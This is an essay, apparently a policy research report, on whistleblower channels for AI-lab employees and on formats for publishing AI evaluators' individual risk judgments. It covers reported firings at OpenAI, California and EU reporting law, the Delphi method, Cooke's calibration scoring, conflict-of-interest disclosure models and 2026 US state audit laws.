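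Later reports added a more specific allegation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Greenblatt. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

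The accounts are hard to separate because Greenblatt had investigated the Hugging Face incident for METR and also worked at Redwood. A conversation with him could have been part of the official investigation or a private exchange between researchers. If the messages have disappeared, no one can use them to prove a leak or to clear the people accused of one, so anyone who uses disappearing messages to speak more freely also loses a record that might later protect them.

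The background also includes an anonymous leak to *The Information*, which published a story on 1 September about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that had caused security concerns. The three deny being the source and say the story damaged their work with other companies. One employee's anonymity can put colleagues who speak openly under more suspicion, and here people known to care about the subject had to answer rumours.

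### Whether the firings chilled debate

Korbak and colleagues fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work closely with outside groups. They argue that if conduct that was normal in September is grounds for dismissal in October, everyone has to guess what is allowed. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three, because employees react to what they believe happened. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set clear rules for working with outside organisations.

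One episode isn't enough to measure an effect on candour. Nobody has published a count of how often OpenAI staff raised concerns before and after October, and the people who have gone quiet are the hardest to find. At about the same time, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, which was another reason for the company to tighten security and for staff to be careful. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so many people there were willing to join a public appeal about safety, at least before the firings.

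Complaints about fear of speaking predate the October firings. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risks. OpenAI did not respond to that report. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a later case, in which the company denied the departing researcher's claim, saying that it had expanded its economic research. If employees were already cautious in 2024, the October firings may have added less to their caution than the timing suggests.

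In late October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin, their letter also describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A safer way to reach the same executives probably wouldn't have changed their answer, but a way to reach somebody outside the company might have.

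### Confidential and anonymous channels in law

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and promises not to reveal the name. With an anonymous report, even the recipient doesn't know who sent it. A confidential channel makes it easier to confirm the sender's job and ask follow-up questions, but the sender has to trust the recipient.

California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, provides for both named and anonymous reports. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the sender every month on their response, and tell their directors about such reports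 at least once a quarter. From 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports received.

METR, Redwood and journalists aren't on the list of protected recipients, so an employee who takes a concern to METR has to rely on company rules or other laws for protection. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI's rules were unclear.

The European Commission opened an encrypted reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, and the AI Office can still send them questions through it. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive covers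 only breaches of EU law, whereas an employee in California can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

Reporting anonymously can make legal protection harder to claim. In California, an employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who reported anonymously may fail at the first step, because the company can say it never knew who sent the report. The EU directive protects anonymous reporters who are later identified, but they too may have to prove that the employer had worked out who they were.

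### What readers can't check about an anonymous warning

Wang's letter with Korbak and Balesni shows how much names can add to a warning. Readers can learn that Korbak worked on why newer models had become harder to monitor, and that Balesni helped found Apollo Research. They can also learn that all three had just lost their jobs, which is a reason to consider whether anger influenced the letter. Readers could not have learned any of this if the letter had been signed only "three OpenAI employees".

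Named warnings tend to come from people who are leaving their jobs. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who left publicly within about a week in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, who resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Named former employees have less to fear and their warnings are easier to check, but they no longer see the latest models. Their warnings may therefore be out of date, while current warnings from anonymous staff are hard for the public to verify.

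An anonymous warning is much weaker evidence when the reader doesn't know whether the source had access. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has switched off an important safeguard. An insider with access would raise the alarm 60% of the time if this were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Someone guessing from rumours would raise it 30% of the time either way. If the reader thinks an anonymous source is equally likely to be an insider or someone guessing, the warning raises the probability to 39%. If the reader knows the source had access, the probability rises to 75%.

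### Intermediaries who vouch for a source

A trusted intermediary can vouch for an anonymous source without revealing their name. It can confirm that the person works where they claim to, saw the documents at first hand, and isn't in a pay dispute or about to join a rival. Journal editors vouch for anonymous referees by checking their expertise before sending them a paper, and newspapers vouch for a source when they describe them as someone familiar with the matter. Similarly, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, lets employees question independent experts anonymously. This helps them find out whether a concern is sound before they risk anything by reporting it.

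An intermediary can also check whether two sources are independent, which readers can't do when a newspaper cites "two people". In the example above, a second insider who reached the same view separately would raise the probability from 75% to 97%, but one who had heard it from the first would leave it at 75%.

The more an intermediary reveals to make a source credible, the easier the source is to identify. A company might have 5,000 employees, of whom 200 work on safety and 12 monitor a particular model. Describing the source as a safety employee leaves the company with 200 suspects, while mentioning the monitoring team leaves it with 12. If the company can also search phones, as OpenAI reportedly did, the intermediary's discretion may not protect the source.

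Intermediaries that handle tips from laboratory employees need secure systems and clear rules about which staff can learn an employee's name. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the most restricted of which keeps information from most of METR's staff. METR wrote these rules mainly to protect material it receives from developers, governments and other research organisations, but an intermediary for employees would need something similar. It would also need enough independence to publish a warning that a company disliked. METR depends on AI companies for access, so an employee might reasonably prefer to take a complaint about one of them to a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist.

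## Ways to publish individual judgments while protecting those who made them

An intermediary can vouch for a single employee without naming them. An evaluation team has several people to protect and also wants readers to know what they think. It can publish some of what each member believes in formats between a signed opinion and an unsigned institutional report.

### Five estimates

Suppose five evaluators test a model and separately estimate the chance that it crosses a danger threshold, such as giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon. Their estimates are 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 40%.

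| What the team publishes | What a reader learns | What a reader can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is unlikely to cross the threshold" | The team is not very worried | Any figure, or whether anyone objected |
| The median, 5% | The middle view | Whether the highest figure was 6% or 99% |
| The mean, 12.4% | The average view | That four of the five gave a lower figure |
| The five figures without names | How far the team disagrees | Whether the person who said 40% knows more than the others |
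| The five figures with names | Who said 40%, and so their expertise and past employers | What the figures would have been without names |

The consensus sentence may misstate the fifth evaluator's view. On the climate panel's scale, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 33%, so she could not honestly sign it. The team would have to persuade her, use vaguer words, or write "most of us", as METR did at Anthropic.

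If a government requires extra safeguards whenever the risk exceeds 10%, the choice between the median and the mean decides whether the model needs them, because only the mean is above 10%. One person's estimate accounts for 8 of the mean's 12.4 points. If she noticed something that the others missed, even the mean is too low, but if she misread a test log, the median is the better guide. Readers can see from the unattributed list, but not from the median or mean alone, that they need to find out which happened. The list becomes much more useful if the team adds the reasons for the highest and lowest figures.

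### How easily a company could trace the 40%

Leaving out the names only partly protects the fifth evaluator. The company usually knows who tested its model, so a random guess has a one in five chance of being right. Suppose one evaluator asked unusually worried questions during the tests, making her four times as likely as any colleague to be the author of the 40%. The company should then put the chance that it was her at 50%. If two of the others later tell a journalist that the model looked safe to them, and the company believes them, the chance rises to 67%.

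Her reasons may identify her. If the note beside the 40% discusses how to grow a virus and the team has one virologist, the company will know who wrote it. A series of reports can also expose her. If she leaves the team and the high figure disappears from the next report, people will conclude that it was hers. Code numbers, like those in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, let outsiders follow each person's record over time, but anyone who identifies one of her estimates can then find all the others.

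Meanwhile, her four colleagues come under some suspicion for a figure they didn't give.

An institute can reduce the risk that evaluators are identified, but not remove it. It could publish ranges, such as "one estimate between 25% and 50%", and have an editor remove technical clues from the evaluators' reasons. It could also pool estimates from several teams, if they have all tested the same model. With twenty evaluators from four institutes, someone guessing at random who made a particular estimate would be right one time in twenty. None of these steps hides an evaluator from their own manager unless someone outside the team collects the estimates.

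### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps experts anonymous to one another while they form their judgments. A facilitator sends them a question, and they answer separately. The facilitator then summarizes the answers for everyone, often with the median and the range of the middle half, and asks those outside that range to explain their answers. The others see the explanations without names, and everyone answers again. After a few rounds, the facilitator reports the final median and spread.

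In the example, the middle half of the estimates runs from 5% to 10%, so the evaluators who said 2% and 40% would have to explain theirs. Their colleagues would judge the arguments without knowing whether they came from the team's leader or its newest member. This removes one source of conformity, deference to particular people, but another remains because evaluators can still see where the group's estimates cluster and can avoid writing an explanation by moving their own into the middle half.

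In an early Delphi experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody knew the right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the estimates had become more accurate or had only moved closer together. In a 1999 review of later experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi panels beat a simple combination of separate estimates and two in which they did worse. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured group methods.

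If an AI institute used Delphi and published only the final round, an estimate could fall from 40% to 15% between rounds without readers knowing. Publishing the first and last rounds, along with the experts' reasons, would show readers how much opinion moved and let them judge whether the arguments justified the change.

### Scores in place of names

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives readers some of what a name would tell them. Experts answer the question that matters and also a set of test questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each one they give a low, a middle and a high figure, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low figure 5% of the time and above the high figure 5% of the time. The analysts then compute a calibration score:

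score = P(χ² ≥ 2n × Σ s × ln(s / p))

Here n is the number of test questions, and χ² is a random variable with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The sum runs over the four intervals that an expert's three figures create, with p the share of truths that should fall in each interval (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and s the share that did. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done this badly by chance. On twenty questions, an expert scores 1 if the truth falls outside the range twice, once at each end, and about 0.006 if it falls outside eight times, four at each end. Analysts multiply this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and often give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

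The published study normally lists the experts but labels their estimates "Expert A", "Expert B" and so on. The analysts keep a record of which expert each label refers to, so a reviewer can check the work. Bamber's survey of ice-sheet specialists, which Cooke co-authored, used this method.

The scores could greatly change the five evaluators' combined estimate. If the one who said 40% had done best and earned a weight of 0.4, while the others had 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in the order of their estimates, the result would be 19.2%. If she had failed the test and the other four were weighted equally, it would be 5.5%. Readers could use her score to judge how far to trust her without knowing who she was.

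The method depends on good test questions. An institute could ask its evaluators to predict a new model's results before running the tests, then check their predictions within days. But skill at predicting test scores may be weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Signed dissents and named leads

A body can also publish one agreed text and let anyone who disagrees sign a separate statement. On the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines, members who disagree with the committee's opinion on a drug can add their reasons and names to the published assessment. Nobody has to sign, so even when a report has no dissents, some members may have disagreed but been unwilling to say so in public.

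Signing a judgment suits people who have little to lose. The physicist Richard Feynman, already famous and with no career at NASA to protect, wrote a personal appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He signed the appendix but left out the engineers' names. A respected outsider could report the judgments of junior AI evaluators in the same way.

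The institute could also let the dissenter file a sealed, signed copy and open it later. This would protect her while the company was angriest and let her claim credit if events proved her right. But if dissenters choose when to open their statements, those who turned out to be wrong will leave theirs shut, and dissent will look more reliable than it is. The institute could prevent this by opening them all on a fixed date, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts.

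Alternatively, a named lead can sign for the team, as an audit partner does, but readers still don't learn what the other members thought. This format is more useful when the lead also publishes the unattributed list of individual judgments. The lead then has to explain in public why the team's answer is "unlikely" when one member said 40%, and that member doesn't have to defend the figure herself.

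### Publishing the mix of conflicts

These formats differ in how much they reveal about judgments. Lukyanov and Salakhov instead ask how much to reveal about conflicts of interest when every judgment is attributed to a named expert. In their model, experts report whether something is dangerous or safe. Each has some evidence and a conflict, such as shares in the company or a grant from its critics, that makes one answer more comfortable to give. An auditor knows the conflicts and, before anyone reports, commits to one of three rules: publish nothing about conflicts, publish each expert's conflict, or publish only how many experts have conflicts favoring each answer. The experts then file sealed reports, and the auditor releases whatever the rule requires. The public later learns the truth and revises its opinion of each expert's ability.

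When experts agree, readers can learn as much about the danger from a count of how many have interests favoring each answer as from a full list of who has which interests. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is dangerous, each of two experts has evidence that is right 75% of the time, and half of experts follow their evidence when it conflicts with their interests. Both experts say "dangerous". If both experts' interests favor that answer, the chance of danger is 66%. It is 81% if their interests favor opposite answers, and 90% if both experts' interests favor "safe". A reader who knows nothing about the experts' interests, and assumes they are equally likely to favor either answer, would put it at 74%.

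Knowing which expert has which conflict adds nothing. This is easiest to see when Ann says "dangerous", Ben says "safe", and one of them leans each way. Perhaps both said what suited them, or perhaps both went against their interests. Each story is just as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, so the reader stays at 50% either way. The general formula for the odds of danger, starting from an even chance, is

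ln(odds) = D × ln(Q / (1 − Q)) + (N − 2K − D) × ln((1 − xQ) / (1 − x(1 − Q)))

where N is the number of experts, K is how many lean toward "dangerous", D is how many more said "dangerous" than lean that way, Q is the experts' average accuracy, and x is the share who follow their evidence when it conflicts with their interests. No term depends on which expert has which conflict.

The three rules differ in how strongly they encourage experts to follow the evidence. In a large panel where hardly anyone goes against their interests, the gain in reputation from going against them is 1 under full attribution, 4 under secrecy and 5 under the count.

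Full attribution does worst because it gives experts an excuse. If readers know that an expert owns shares in a company and she calls its model safe, they learn little about her ability, since any shareholder might have said the same. Her reputation hardly suffers if the model proves dangerous. Under secrecy readers can't make that allowance. For a panel of any size, the gain from following the evidence is

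- full attribution: χx / ((2 − x)² − d²x²)
- secrecy: χx / (1 − d²x²)

where d is 2Q − 1, a measure of average skill, and χ is the same constant in both. When x is close to zero, the first denominator is close to 4 and the second close to 1. The gap closes as experts become more candid. If half of them are right 90% of the time and the rest 60%, and a fifth follow their evidence against their interests, doing so gains an expert 0.009 in reputation under attribution and 0.030 under secrecy. If everyone follows the evidence, the gain is 0.2 under both.

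The count adds an effect that works across the whole panel. Suppose that eight members lean toward the answer that proves right, but nine give it. At least one of the nine must have gone against a conflict of interest. Nobody outside knows which one, so all nine share the credit, and experts have another reason to want to be among them. In a small panel this effect is too weak to make up for the excuse that the count still partly provides:

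| Number of experts | Full attribution | Secrecy | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Very many | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Publishing the count gives a stronger incentive than secrecy once there are ten experts. For a team of five, it gives about three times the incentive of full attribution, but less than secrecy. The team would have to decide whether the information readers gain is worth the weaker incentive.

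The ratios assume that the question has two answers, that the experts are equally likely to lean either way, and that their conflicts are independent. They also assume that the experts don't know their own ability, can't talk before they report, and don't learn the mix of conflicts until their reports are locked. The claim that the count loses no information still holds when conflicts are lopsided or tend to go together, but it can fail if conflicts change people's reports in more complicated ways. Lukyanov and Salakhov give an example in which the same reports and the same count favour different answers, depending on who has which conflict.

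The 1 to 4 to 5 ratio also assumes that the truth eventually comes out, which may not happen in AI evaluation. If it never does, attribution and secrecy both give no incentive at the point where the ratio applies, while the count gives up to 3 on the same scale, and about 1.5 for a panel of five. This result covers only incentives near that point, and Lukyanov and Salakhov don't show that they would be enough to produce honest reports. When the truth does come out, they find conditions in which experts report only their interests under attribution or secrecy, while the count can support some honest reporting. Those conditions require experts who are right less than about 72% of the time, and even then everyone may report their interests.

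For AI evaluators, the hardest condition to meet may be that outsiders don't already know their conflicts of interest. Anyone can look up whether an evaluator used to work at OpenAI, so publishing a count wouldn't hide that. The rule would work better for private interests, such as shareholdings or a job offer. It wouldn't hide the 40%, though, because the reports themselves carry names. Lukyanov and Salakhov don't claim that any institution uses exactly this rule, so the evidence for it is entirely theoretical.

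### Different reports for different readers

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an expert body that a government or other authority approves to check AI systems.

- The company under assessment and the body that oversees IVOs get the full report, as do regulators and courts where they need it.
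- People settling a dispute get the parts that concern it.
- If the assessment covers both an AI developer and a business using its model, each gets the findings about its own system without the other's secrets.
- Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.
- The public gets a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations.

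This arrangement protects trade secrets but doesn't specify whether readers learn the evaluators' names. If the full report included them, the company, but not the public, would learn who wrote the harshest passages. A version designed to protect evaluators would include names and individual estimates in the oversight body's copy but not in the company's. The oversight body could then check for conflicts of interest and compare each person's judgments with later events.

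Kalkar and colleagues propose certifying evaluators and testing their skill, if possible with trial cases mixed into ordinary work so that the evaluators don't know which are tests. Like Cooke's scores, certification and testing would tell readers something about the evaluators' competence without naming them. They also want reports to explain conflicting results and to treat "not enough evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. None of these proposals would require the public statement to disclose that one evaluator in five saw a serious danger.

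### What the new state laws reveal

Several US states passed laws on AI evaluators in 2026. Illinois is the first to require independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, the requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Whom it covers | Does it identify individuals? |
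|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors of the largest AI developers | Yes. The report lists the staff involved, and the lead auditor signs it |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law, from 2029 | Not necessarily. The public register shows business names |
| California SB 813 | Bodies that apply to the state for designation as IVOs | No requirement to name staff |
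| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five approved entities | Approval goes to entities |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to name the lead auditor, list the team and disclose the staff's conflicts of interest. However, the developer publishes the report and may redact it for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. A developer might argue that "public safety" covers its auditors' names, though it would have to describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. The lead auditor signs a judgment on whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own safety plan. This is narrower than the five evaluators' question, and nobody has to sign an estimate of how dangerous a model is.

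California's laws focus on organisations rather than individuals. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state must have rules for designating IVOs by 2028, but no company has to hire one. IVOs report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding. Connecticut's approach also focuses on organisations, and the state's consumer protection department chooses the participants (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

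AB 1405 creates the register. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the audited company receives the audit report with a statement signed by "the AI auditor". The law defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so a firm's signature is enough. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysed, would have required each auditor to sign.

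Some of the law's rules still apply to individuals. People can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and a firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a position at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company within a year of the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. The state will let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, but people outside the audit will struggle to spot a breach of the employment rules because they can look up the firm but not the people it sent.
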